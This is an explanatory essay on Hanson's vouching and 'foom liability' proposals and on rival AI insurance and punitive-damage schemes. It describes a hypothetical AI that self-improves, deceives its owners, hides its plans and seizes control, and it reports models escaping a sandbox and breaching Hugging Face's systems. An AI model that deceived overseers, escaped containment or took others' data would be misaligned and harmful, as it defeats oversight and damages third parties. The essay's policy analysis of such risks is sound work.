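# Robin Hanson's vouching proposal and compulsory liability insurance for AI systems

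## How vouching would work in criminal law

Vouching is a proposed system of criminal law in which everyone must have an insurer who pays their fines. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed it in blog posts and talks, and calls the insurer a "voucher". Because vouchers pay for their clients' crimes, their contracts may allow them to monitor clients, restrict what they do, and punish them after a conviction. The state still decides what counts as a crime and how large each fine is. Private bounty hunters, whom the state pays for each conviction, do the work of detectives and prosecutors. Hanson has also applied vouching to the spread of infection. His separate proposal, "foom liability", would require the owners of AI systems to insure against certain harms.

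### Fines, care and people who cannot pay

The law has two main rules for making people pay for harm they cause. Under negligence, they are liable only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, they are liable however careful they were. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, point out that strict liability requires less information, because a court has to measure the harm but need not work out how much care would have been right. Strict liability also gives people a reason to do less of a risky activity. Every mile driven adds some risk, so drivers who pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to drive fewer miles, while drivers who are liable only for careless driving do not. Negligence has an advantage where people dislike risk, because those who take due care have little liability to fear.

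The usual formula for a fine, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, is h/p, where h is the harm and p is the chance of catching the offender. Anyone considering the act then expects to pay p × h/p = h, so people who are indifferent to risk will commit it only if they gain more than others lose. If each fine costs the public an amount k to impose, the fine should be h/p + k. Gary Becker added in 1968 that the state can save on detection by raising fines and catching fewer offenders. Fines are also cheaper than prison, because a fine only moves money from one party to another. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend using prison only after fines have exhausted the offender's wealth.

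Many offenders cannot pay the damages they may owe. Economists call such people "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986) analysed the problem with a model of accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Judgment-proof people take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily, because they can lose no more than they own. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes this person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm.

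Whether the insured person also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can observe it. In Shavell's example, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to a person without insurance. It is worth $500 to a person with $500,000 of cover if the insurer notices and lowers the premium. An insurer who cannot observe care must charge careful and careless clients the same, so the cover weakens their motive to be careful. This moral hazard can make compulsory insurance worse than a rule that simply keeps people with few assets out of the activity. Shavell also finds that the best requirement may be less than full cover, because some people who cannot afford the premium would gain more from the activity than the expected harm.

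Hanson models vouching on compulsory car insurance. In *Punishment*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he records with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he describes how this insurance disciplines drivers even though they never pay a claim themselves. Insurers raise premiums after accidents and offer a discount to drivers who accept a black box that records where and how fast they drive. Hanson wants to extend the arrangement to every legal liability and give insurers many more ways to influence their clients.

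### From bounty hunters to vouchers

Hanson began with detection, proposing in the post *Expand Bounty Hunting* a bounty for anyone who convinces a court that a particular person in custody committed a crime. The bounty would rise with the time since the crime, so that the state pays little for easy cases and more for hard ones. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the verdict, would determine when to detain a suspect and which firm may prosecute. The scheme did not yet include insurance, and Hanson treated what happens to the guilty as a separate issue. The evidence came from American bail agents, whose clients turn up for trial more often than people released in other ways. This is suggestive at best, because the agents choose their clients carefully, as noted in a 2008 New York Times article on bail that the post quotes.

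Hanson introduced the insurance requirement in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, which Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* dates to 15 January 2018. He proposed that everyone carry at least a few million dollars of cover against legal liability, that fines become the official punishment for nearly every crime, and that competing bounty hunters detect and prosecute crimes. He did not claim that these parts were very original. Extinction Bounties, a project to use the scheme against dangerous technologies, lists several forerunners. Becker and George Stigler suggested in 1974 that enforcers should keep the fines they collect, and Murray Rothbard imagined in 1975 that insurers would compensate the victims of crime and then hunt down the offenders. Hanson's scheme instead insures the possible offender, so the insurer loses money whenever a client is convicted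 and has a contract with the person best able to prevent the crime.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, which the same chronology dates to 3 May 2019, Hanson called the combination "fine-insured bounties" and gave the formula for the fine: the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus enforcement costs. The word "voucher" comes from *Who Vouches For You?*, a short summary of the proposal. It notes that people in ancient towns trusted strangers more if a local vouched for them.

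### One case, from offence to punishment

Suppose a burglary does $10,000 of harm and bounty hunters catch one such burglar in four. The state has set the fine at $40,000 and the bounty at, say, $15,000. A hunter collects evidence, with as much access to the burglar's records as the burglar's privacy terms allow. The hunter can then bring the charge without an arrest, using only the burglar's client number, which Hanson suggests people might wear on a radio tag. If several hunters want the case, *Who Vouches For You?* suggests giving it either to the first to file or to the first with a good chance of winning according to a betting market. A court then hears the accusation much as it would now, and the judge and jury keep some discretion over guilt and the size of the fine.

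Once convicted, the burglar owes $40,000, and the voucher pays whatever the burglar does not. The state passes $15,000 to the hunter and can compensate the victim out of the rest. The voucher then punishes the burglar as their contract provides, at its own expense. The contract might specify a prison term, exile or a payment. Hanson includes torture and death among the possible terms, though in the conversation with Callard he accepts that the state could forbid some of these.

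The state therefore keeps three jobs. *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, a set of Hanson's lecture slides, lists them as defining crimes, judging particular accusations, and setting priorities through the fine and the bounty. The client and voucher settle the rest. A client who wants a lower premium can accept a curfew, an ankle bracelet or limits on travel, or let the voucher read their email. Friends can also agree to share liability, so that all are punished if one is convicted, which gives each a reason to watch the others. Hanson complains that under present criminal law the public argues over a single policy on all these matters and then applies it to everyone.

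Suppose a client has a 1% chance of committing the burglary in a given year. The voucher's expected cost is 1% × 1/4 × $40,000 = $100 a year, which equals the expected harm, 1% × $10,000. (The figures leave out enforcement costs, which would raise the fine, and the voucher's overheads.) If monitoring halves the chance of a burglary, it saves the voucher $50 a year and prevents $50 of expected harm. The voucher and client will adopt monitoring if it costs them less than $50 a year, counting the client's dislike of being watched, so they will adopt it when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

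The same calculation applies to punishment. Suppose the threat of a jail term would halve the chance instead, and that carrying it out would cost client and voucher together the equivalent of $12,000. They would expect to bear that cost in 0.125% of years, or $15 a year on average, against a saving of $50. A client who has already paid the premium loses nothing when the voucher pays the fine, so unless the contract adds monitoring, punishment or a higher premium later, the insurance removes the deterrent. Shavell's condition about observing care applies in full. Hanson addresses this by giving vouchers far more ways to observe and control a client than a car insurer has.

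Going without a voucher is the one offence that a fine cannot punish, because the offender has no insurer to pay it. In *Who Vouches For You?* Hanson wants the penalty to be severe enough to make the offence rare, and raises the possibility that the law would stop protecting such people. *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* has a milder procedure. Nearby vouchers bid in a fast auction to take the person on at the lowest price, and the winner moves the person to a public detention centre, which then acts as voucher until the person finds another. Few people should fall into this position by accident, because vouchers must keep their clients until the clients find new vouchers, parents must arrange vouchers for their children, and immigrants and tourists need one too. The procedure's only help for a person whom no voucher will accept on bearable terms is to make the state the insurer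 of last resort.

### Objections and Hanson's replies

A voucher loses money when a client is convicted, so it benefits if a guilty client isn't caught. One reader of *Who Vouches For You?* pointed out that companies already destroy documents on a schedule for this reason, and that a voucher who reads a client's email might prefer to delete it. For example, if a client's privacy cuts the chance of detection from one in four to one in ten and the fine stays at $40,000, the voucher's yearly cost drops from $100 to $40 even though burglary hasn't fallen. Hanson replies that fines should rise with privacy. At one in ten, the fine becomes $100,000 and the yearly cost returns to $100, so the voucher gains nothing from the client's secrecy.

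To find the right multiple, Hanson would have everyone keep private records for perhaps ten years and choose one of perhaps four levels of privacy. Occasionally, a lottery would force one region to the lowest level. Betting markets would estimate each region's crime rate with and without such a draw, and the ratio of the two would approximate one divided by the chance of catching an offender, presumably because opened records expose crimes that would otherwise stay hidden. This deals reasonably well with privacy that clients choose in advance, but does much less to stop a voucher from destroying evidence after learning that a particular client has just committed a burglary. By then the multiple is fixed, and destroying the evidence saves the voucher an expected $10,000. Preventing that requires an enforceable duty to keep records and hunters who can prove a breach, but proof that evidence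 was destroyed is hard to find.

Blackmail is possible because the fine is larger than the bounty. A hunter with proof of the burglary can collect $15,000 in court, where the voucher would lose $40,000. Both do better if the voucher pays the hunter $27,500 to keep quiet, and if all cases ended that way, the expected price of a burglary would fall from $10,000 to $6,875. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson answers that such deals are risky for the voucher. Other hunters may hold the same evidence, the hunter may be bluffing to record an incriminating conversation, and the hunter could demand more money later. Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban the deals and most contact between hunters and vouchers. But under the ban, a hunter who sees a crime coming can no longer sell the voucher a warning, and may do better by waiting for the crime.

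Elsewhere Hanson recommends keeping the fine and bounty close together, which would remove most of the motive for private settlements. But *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* argues that the gap should usually be wide. Competition pushes hunters' costs up towards the bounty, so if the bounty nearly equals the fine, most of the social cost of the crime comes from pursuing offenders, and legalising the act starts to look attractive. The two recommendations conflict, and for serious crimes the second seems better. Vouching would therefore need a working ban on private settlements in the cases where they pay best. Hunters in English history did accept such settlements, and also faked evidence and coerced witnesses. Hanson replies in *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* that government police have done all these things too, and that he knows of no evidence that they do them less. Rival hunters can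 at least profit by exposing one another, which police in a single force have little reason to do.

Poor and high-risk clients pose a harder problem. If a crime does $1 million of harm, even a 1% yearly chance of committing it costs a voucher an expected $10,000 a year. In Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson gives the example of a young man with a bad record and a minimum-wage income. The contract he can afford puts him in barracks on a logging farm in northern Minnesota, with his email open to the voucher and an escorted trip to town once a week. Callard observes that he is "already in prison to stay out of prison" and finds the arrangement close to slavery. Hanson compares it to other choices that bind people later, such as marriage, a job or a mortgage, and adds that the man could earn looser terms. The state could also subsidise premiums or offer public insurance. Poor people are the usual victims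 of crime, so they would gain most if there were less of it.

The reply is fair for someone who would otherwise be in prison, where the logging farm may well be the better place. It is weaker for people who have committed no crime but resemble those who do. Shavell worried that compulsory insurance would shut some people out of a particular activity, but those people can live without driving or hauling waste. A vouching law covers all of ordinary life, so the only alternative for someone priced out is confinement. Subsidies could fix this, but then the system's fairness would depend on how generous voters are to people who look dangerous. Hanson also foresees clients who accept harsh penalties out of bravado, sure that they will never offend, and hopes that cautionary tales would deter others. Callard's main objection, that private parties should not decide when to confine or hurt someone,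 applies even if every client chooses well.

The remaining difficulty is that the scheme depends on the state's figures. If legislators put the harm of the $10,000 burglary at $30,000, the fine becomes $120,000 and the voucher's yearly cost $300. Client and voucher will then spend up to $150 a year on monitoring that prevents $50 of harm. Hanson admits in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* that the power to set liability is dangerous, and that it matters somewhat more where insurers can pay large sums and hunters enforce every law, but replies that a society that manages the problem tolerably now could continue to do so. This seems too easy, because police and prosecutors now soften bad laws by ignoring them, and vouching would remove that discretion. Even *Extinction Bounties*, which favours the scheme for a few technologies that could end civilisation, considers its enforcement power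 too strong for everyday life. Hanson would also let fines vary with wealth, so that the rich cannot just pay to commit crimes. Such fines would no longer equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so premiums would no longer match the harm.

In a later sketch, which he calls thinking aloud, Hanson would let potential victims, instead of the state, set their own fine and bounty levels for crimes with an identifiable victim. He uses insults as his example. People's radio tags would broadcast the levels they had chosen. To stop people from naming absurd sums, each would pay a yearly fee in proportion to the fine they set. Hanson borrows the idea from property taxes based on values that owners declare, at which they must sell to anyone who offers to buy. He suggests that total fees should roughly equal the total fines offenders pay. If everyone had a 1% yearly chance of suffering the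 burglary, a $40,000 fine would then cost each potential victim $100 a year, the same as the expected fines paid by offenders. The fees could go towards offenders' premiums. For harms spread over many people, groups would pay jointly to raise the fine.

Even when the totals are equal, victims who receive none of the money will choose a fine that matches the harm only if a 1% increase in the fine reduces burglaries by about 1%. If burglaries fall by less than that, victims will find a high fine poor value and set it too low. Somebody therefore still has to choose the fee rate for each kind of crime, which is easier than pricing every harm but open to the same mistakes. Poor people would also buy less protection. Hanson accepts that others would then feel freer to harm them, says efficiency requires this, and again offers a subsidy as the remedy.

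## From crime to pandemics to the owners of AI systems

### Pricing infection

In early 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Hanson applied vouching to infection, a harm that people do to each other without meaning to. *Vouching Fights Pandemics* adds a medical voucher, who pays for a client's treatment and lost salary and owes a third party a large sum if the client dies or becomes disabled. This voucher therefore loses money when a client falls ill. If people can also sue whoever infected them, the legal voucher loses money when a client infects someone else. Both would offer discounts to clients who let them limit travel and contacts, and members of a household could probably save more by sharing one voucher.

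A lockdown applies the same rule to everyone, whereas vouching puts a price on each outing. Suppose going to a wedding carries a 2% chance of infecting another guest, and an infection does $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $400, so a voucher would charge a client about that much to attend. The bride's sister will pay it, but a distant colleague probably won't. The voucher also profits from any cheaper way to cut the risk, such as a test that morning. Hanson expects the limits to be close to those an aggressive government would set, but with exceptions for people who would lose more by staying at home.

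The price is right only if infected people can prove who infected them. Hanson would have people carry a radio tag outside the home and store a sample of spit or skin every week, while phones record nearby tags. A victim's voucher would pool these records with those held by the vouchers of other people who caught a genetically similar pathogen in the same area. It would then list the suspects and sue them all. A lottery would decide which of these small claims go forward, and only then could the voucher demand the stored samples. People could refuse the tags and samples, but they would owe more if caught. If one infection in four leads to a judgment, the award becomes $80,000. If the evidence can only narrow the source to five people, each pays 20%.

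Early in a pandemic, Hanson would also let victims recover whatever they had to pay to the people they infected. If each case leads to two more for four further rounds, infecting one person means paying for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 infections, or $620,000. This creates a strong incentive to contain an outbreak early, but it weakens the incentive for everyone in the middle of the chain, because a voucher that can pass the bill back to an earlier infector gains little by keeping its own client at home. Later in the pandemic, each infection does little extra harm, because most victims would soon have caught the disease from somebody else. Hanson concedes that general legal limits on social contact may make sense once tracing becomes too hard, since liability works only while courts can trace the harm to someone.

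### Foom liability

Hanson's proposal for AI starts from "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves itself very fast and escapes its owners' control. In the version he describes in his 2023 post *Foom Liability*, the owners have an AI work on improving itself. It finds an unusually large innovation, which stays secret, helps with a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. The AI somehow becomes an agent with wide-ranging aims, and its values (whatever best explains its choices, in Hanson's usage) change radically as it grows. The owners notice nothing worrying, or fail to act, until the AI can hide its plans or take control of itself. It keeps growing and eventually kills everyone.

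Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low. He argues that because the scenario is specific, there should be many near misses for every catastrophe. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or try to take control and lose. Or it might succeed at both but lack the range of abilities needed to do existential damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would work to prevent them, and much of that work would also help prevent the worst case.

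Three legal rules follow. Liability should be strict, because nobody knows how much care is enough. The law already treats dynamite and pet tigers this way, while it judges car accidents by negligence. Damages should exceed the victims' loss, because some harms will never lead to a payment. This is the reasoning that divides a fine by the chance of catching the offender, and it applies with most force to extinction, after which nobody can sue. Owners should also have to carry insurance, because the damages might exceed their wealth. Hanson's formula for the damages is:

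D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner owes and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, that the formula adds in every case. F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
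- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

If M = $1 million, H = $10 million and F = 2, the formula gives $11 million with none of the conditions, $88 million with three and $2.816 billion with all eight. Hanson later told a questioner that the rule covers only harms in which at least one condition was present, so the smallest award here would be $22 million, and ordinary liability law would cover harms with none. M matters most when the harm is small. An incident that does $100,000 of harm with five conditions present costs the owner $35.2 million, but would cost $3.2 million without M. In a June 2024 note, Hanson adds that most of this money should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims.

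The required insurance would not cover the full damages that the formula sets for larger harms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has his own plan for punitive damages, says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, that current policies tend to have a limit of around $10 billion. At F = 2 and N = 8, a policy of that size covers the full damages only for harms of up to about $38 million. For larger harms, the rest of the deterrent has to come from the owner's other assets.

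### Victims, near misses and proof

Hanson's rule creates liability only when somebody suffers a harm that the owner had a duty to avoid. If an AI escapes and is back under control an hour later, having hurt nobody, its owners owe nothing, even if it came very close to causing a catastrophe. This gap is limited because most escapes would involve breaking into someone's computers, and M makes even a minor loss expensive. But escapes within the owner's own systems, which are the easiest to hide, would still create no liability.

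Whether near misses outnumber catastrophes depends on how likely each step toward catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe requires eight independent steps, each with probability q. The chance that exactly seven occur is then 8(1 − q)/q times the chance that all eight do. If q is one half, there are eight such near misses for every catastrophe, but if q is 0.9, there are fewer than one. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a system that can deceive its owners is more able to take control from them. A long list of required steps therefore supports Hanson's argument only if each is quite likely not to occur even when the others do.

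Near misses could also be common overall and still not come before the catastrophe. Weil thinks this matters less than it seems, because companies respond to the damages they expect, so a high chance of at least one near miss beforehand would be enough. He admits that companies might fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing the cause of the large ones, and that some dangers may have no near misses at all. Other policies would have to deal with those dangers.

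A July 2026 case shows how the formula might apply. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, so H was probably small. Three conditions fit fairly easily, because the models acted as agents, had a wide scope of tasks, and took someone else's data. Two more are arguable, because leaving the sandbox might count as fighting for control and OpenAI may have monitored the models negligently. If H was $1 million, and M and F are the same as before, the formula gives $16 million for three conditions and $64 million for five.

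Why OpenAI lost control would matter less under strict liability than it did in public argument. Hugging Face demanded $100 million, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* presents the amount owed as depending on whether the models escaped by themselves or an engineer had set up the sandbox wrongly, in which case OpenAI would owe little more than an apology. Under Hanson's formula, OpenAI would owe damages either way, and the engineer's mistake might double them. Negligence would therefore still affect damages through the list of conditions, although Hanson chose strict liability to spare courts from judging how much care was enough.

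Proving that an AI's values changed would be harder still. Hanson's definition helps, because a court can compare a system's choices at two dates without understanding its workings. The owner must have kept old versions and logs, as people in the pandemic scheme keep weekly samples. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. But a change in values has no such clear sign. A system may choose differently because it has become more capable or its task has changed, and a system that hides its plans leaves a misleading record.

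Weil objects more broadly that the formula is arbitrary, that many of the conditions are matters of degree, and that weighting them all equally is unpersuasive. By his account, Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects they would still have a lot of it. That seems right. In the worked example, finding that a fourth condition was present raises the damages from $88 million to $176 million. Two of the eight conditions, acting as an agent and having a wide scope, also now describe many ordinary AI products, so they are less useful for identifying the dangerous cases.

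Strict liability is the part of Hanson's proposal closest to existing law. Keith Porcaro proposes much the same in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written after the Hugging Face breach. Weil believes that American courts could extend strict liability to some AI development on their own, though he doesn't expect them to. Hanson's multipliers would need legislation, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness. They might still face a constitutional challenge, because the Constitution limits how far punitive damages may exceed the victim's loss.

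### Support, doubts and Hanson's advice to the White House

Hanson quotes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition. Without it, an owner could move to a country that doesn't have the rule.

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, replied in a post with the same title, *Foom Liability* (2023). At first he thought the idea was close to a total ban on advanced AI, but he came to prefer it to any likely pause or ban. He would require the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. He guesses that this would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can pay for extinction. He hopes it would restrain overconfident laboratories.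 Their managers may dismiss the risk of extinction, but an insurer who sees a 5% chance that their system starts a minor war will charge them for that risk.

Assuming an international agreement, McCluskey gives rough odds for five outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Insurers refuse cover, which permanently bans advanced AI | 5% |
| A leaky ban delays AI by perhaps one to five years, while start-ups build systems that fall outside the legal definition | 55% |
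| Insurers learn to price the risk, and laboratories do more safety research | 10% |
| Only a few rich companies can afford cover | 10% |
| Development continues at full speed | 20% |

In the third outcome, which McCluskey hopes for, insurers first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, then sell one for $5 billion and later several for $3 billion. For $100 billion of cover, a $3 billion premium implies at most about a 3% chance of a full claim. McCluskey offers no reason to think insurers could estimate such a probability, and he puts the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%. He still thinks the rule is worth trying because he considers the situation so dangerous. He expects most enforcement problems to come from identifying which research is risky enough to need insurance, and he expects some countries to allow insurers who could never pay claims. He worries most that China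 will see the rule partly as an attempt to keep it out of the AI revolution, which would add to the pressure on China to blockade Taiwan.

One reader objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and that governments could more simply forbid the risky behaviour. Another replied that the extra damages would apply to real harms that share causes with larger ones. For example, letting an AI send emails without supervision could lead to a fraud or help someone engineer a pandemic. The first reader largely accepted this once it was clear that Hanson wanted extra damages for harms that already create liability. McCluskey, however, wants penalties where Hanson's rule may provide none. He imagines an AI that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and is shut down without clear harm to innocent people. He suggests a penalty of around $10 billion for such a case. At F = 2, even with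 all eight conditions present, M and H would have to total $39 million to reach that sum.

When the White House asked for comments on AI policy in 2025, Hanson advised it to "do nothing" and rely on ordinary liability law, rather than recommending foom liability. He later explained that he does think foom liability would be better than doing nothing, but he expected officials to reduce any comment to whether AI is a problem, and to count a proposal for special liability as a yes. He expected the resulting laws to be worse than none because both the public and experts had so little experience of AI going wrong. That reason has weakened since the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that the attorneys general of over a dozen states have asked OpenAI to keep its records of the incident.

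### What a voucher for an AI owner would do

Hanson's vouching posts concern people, and he does not seem to have proposed vouchers for AI systems or their owners. Like vouching, his foom liability proposal requires insurance and charges more than the harm done to make up for cases that go unpunished. But it has no bounty hunters and does not let insurers punish their clients. Combining the two proposals is an inference from his work, though a natural one.

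Others have already proposed using bounties to deter AI development. A simple version is Virtual Instinct's *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, which Extinction Bounties dates to 2 April 2023. A state would fine anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000, or preferably much more, and pay the fine to whoever reported them. Any colleague could then profit by informing, and insurers would charge more to people who buy many of the chips used to train AI. Virtual Instinct calls it a "hare-brained scheme" and notes that offenders who report themselves would get their own fines back. Making the bounty smaller than the fine would fix that. The larger problem is that the scheme punishes AI research whether or not it does harm, so the state has to define which research is forbidden. McCluskey expects the same problem to let some research escape a ban.

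In *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, Extinction Bounties would keep insurance voluntary for most people, is undecided about requiring it of software engineers, and would jail offenders who run out of money. It argues that skilled, well-paid people have a lot to lose and would buy cover anyway. Some would, but those most confident that their work is safe have the least reason to buy it, and they are the people McCluskey most wants an insurer to examine.

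If an AI owner had a full voucher, their contract would set the safety terms that the law leaves open. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* illustrates this with a story about a biochemist whose insurer wants the power to shut down her employer's fermenter remotely. It also lists live monitoring, compulsory logs and secure design as possible terms. For an AI owner, the terms might include limits on internet access during tests and the insurer's right to suspend the system. An owner with a 1% yearly chance of the $88 million incident has expected claims of $880,000 a year, so monitoring that halves the chance is worth buying if it costs less than $440,000 a year. If suspending the system for a day costs $1 million and would prevent the incident, the insurer and owner together gain from suspending it once the chance of the incident exceeds about 1.1%. For the $2.816 billion incident, the threshold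 is about 0.04%. The right to suspend the system is useful only while the system cannot resist suspension, so the insurer has to act on early signs.

Fines and bounties would also cover near misses that have no victim. The state could fine the owner for the escape itself, at M × F^N, which is $32 million with five conditions present, and pay part of the fine to an employee who proves the escape happened. This may be the most useful thing vouching could add to foom liability. It also brings back the earlier problem of concealment, because an insurer who finds such an escape in the logs would have a reason to hide it.

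All this requires an identifiable owner. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* states that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. But the owner can be hard to identify. Hugging Face at first did not know which model had attacked it, and Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that the model was its own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single "agent" is often several instances running on more than one model. One company may also have trained the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it. Under vouching, every agent could have an identifier tied to an insurer, like the client number that Hanson would have people wear. His rule for uncertain infections could divide the damages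 among several suspects, but N would differ for each suspect's system, so a court would have to calculate each share separately.

Some systems may have no owner to insure. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers cases in which the agent is the only identifiable party, and mentions a proposal by President Milei of Argentina to let AI agents own and manage companies. The equivalent of holding people without vouchers in a detention centre would be to require the company whose computers run an uninsured agent to isolate it until an insurer accepts it, or be liable for its harms. This would give hosts a strong reason to check for insurance. It would not work for agents running on stolen computers or in countries that ignore the rule, and an AI that escaped as in Hanson's scenario would probably be one of those.

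## Other designs for AI liability and insurance

### Payment before the disaster

Foom liability collects money only after someone is harmed, so it can deter extinction only by penalizing near misses. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers be charged for the risk itself. He points out that an ordinary insurer would sell cover against destroying the world for very little, because it would never have to pay a claim. Under his "apocalypse insurance", developers would instead pay everyone they endanger up front, in return for permission to take the risk.

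Soares sees this as a trade. An aeroplane flying over a house puts the people inside at slight risk, and in principle the airline could pay them a small sum that leaves both sides better off. A developer could lower its payments by behaving more safely. US agencies value a life at $10 million, according to the host of AXRP. At that value, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would cost a developer $10 per person, or $80 billion a year for eight billion people. A 1% yearly chance would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, so for anyone who believes the risk is that high, the scheme amounts to a ban.

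Soares suggests that large prediction markets might estimate the risk. But people who bet on extinction cannot collect if they win, so these markets would probably underestimate it. He leaves open how to count future people and whether developers could pay with a share of the value their AI creates. Unlike vouching, the scheme has no insurer with a contractual right to inspect or restrict developers, although somebody would have to watch them closely to set their payments. Soares doesn't expect any country to adopt the scheme, and advocates an international shutdown of AI development, enforced by states.

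### Punitive damages in near misses

Weil's 2024 proposal is meant to collect the same expected cost through the courts. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but could have caused far more, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the risk it took. In AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system that has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected toll is 100 + 8,000 deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million per death. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the damages in that lawsuit would have to be $810 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal $81 billion.

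Punitive damages would also depend on how much precautions against the actual harm would reduce the larger risk. They would be high if an agent broke out of its test environment and corrupted a stranger's files, because better containment prevents both that harm and worse ones. They would be low or zero if a chatbot libeled somebody.

Weil's formula tracks expected harm better than Hanson's. Suppose two developers each cause $10 million of harm with three of Hanson's conditions present, but one took ten times the risk of extinction. With the figures used earlier, each would pay $88 million under Hanson's formula, while under Weil's the riskier one would pay about ten times as much in punitive damages as the other. But Weil's approach requires a jury to estimate a probability on which experts differ enormously, which he admits is very hard. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested spending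 a year on a checklist that approximates Weil's formula and leaves juries little discretion. Weil thought this would be valuable. A legislature could write the checklist into law, whereas judges acting alone would probably only let an expert witness present it. Hanson's list of conditions could be a starting point, with a separate weight for each.

Weil worries less about jury errors, as long as awards are right on average. But getting the average right is enough only if companies can pay each award in full. Say the right award is $10 billion, and juries award $2 billion or $18 billion equally often. A developer whose assets and insurance total $10 billion will then pay $6 billion on average, so random errors weaken the deterrent even when juries are unbiased.

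Like Hanson, Weil would make developers buy insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only with that much cover. Weil would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable and raise it for developers who can buy more cover. If a developer can buy $100 billion of cover, only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages. If several companies trained, adapted and deployed a system, the victim could in most American states collect the whole award from any liable company, which could then recover shares from the others. Hanson's rule for several suspects would instead require the victim to divide the damages.

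### A government fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do all this. The small harms that go with large risks may be hard to identify, estimates would vary widely between courts, and companies might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety measures. Trout proposes that the government insure developers and charge them in advance. Anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each possible disaster would be, and experts would be surveyed to estimate its probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would add $100 million to the fee.

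The survey uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 that pays people to answer honestly even when nobody will ever learn the true answer. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of the share of experts who gave it to the average share they predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether a run of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster. If 30% say yes, but on average they had predicted that 20% would, each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each no scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Yes scores higher, although most experts said no, because it was more common than they expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of how the experts answer.

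Honesty pays because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will suspect that others have seen similar ones. This expert therefore expects more "yes" answers than the group as a whole will predict, which makes "yes" the answer most likely to be surprisingly common in the expert's view. The reasoning works if experts expect most of the others to be honest too. The method avoids the problem with Soares's prediction markets because it doesn't need a disaster to settle the question. But it rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so the fee will be wrong if most of them make the same mistake.

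Developers would answer the survey too, and have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would either make the payments for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Under the second rule, a high estimate raises only rivals' fees. That makes it harder for developers to agree to lie, but may also encourage them to exaggerate. Trout would therefore survey far more independent experts than developers, fine collusion and reward people who report it.

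The fee also has to reward care. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear operators paid, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and gives a sample survey question that mentions only the amount of computing power. If all the questions were like this, careful and careless developers would pay the same for a run of the same size. Weil makes this objection in AXRP to taxes on AI in general. Trout mentions setting a separate fee for each developer, which could fix the problem if experts knew enough about each one.

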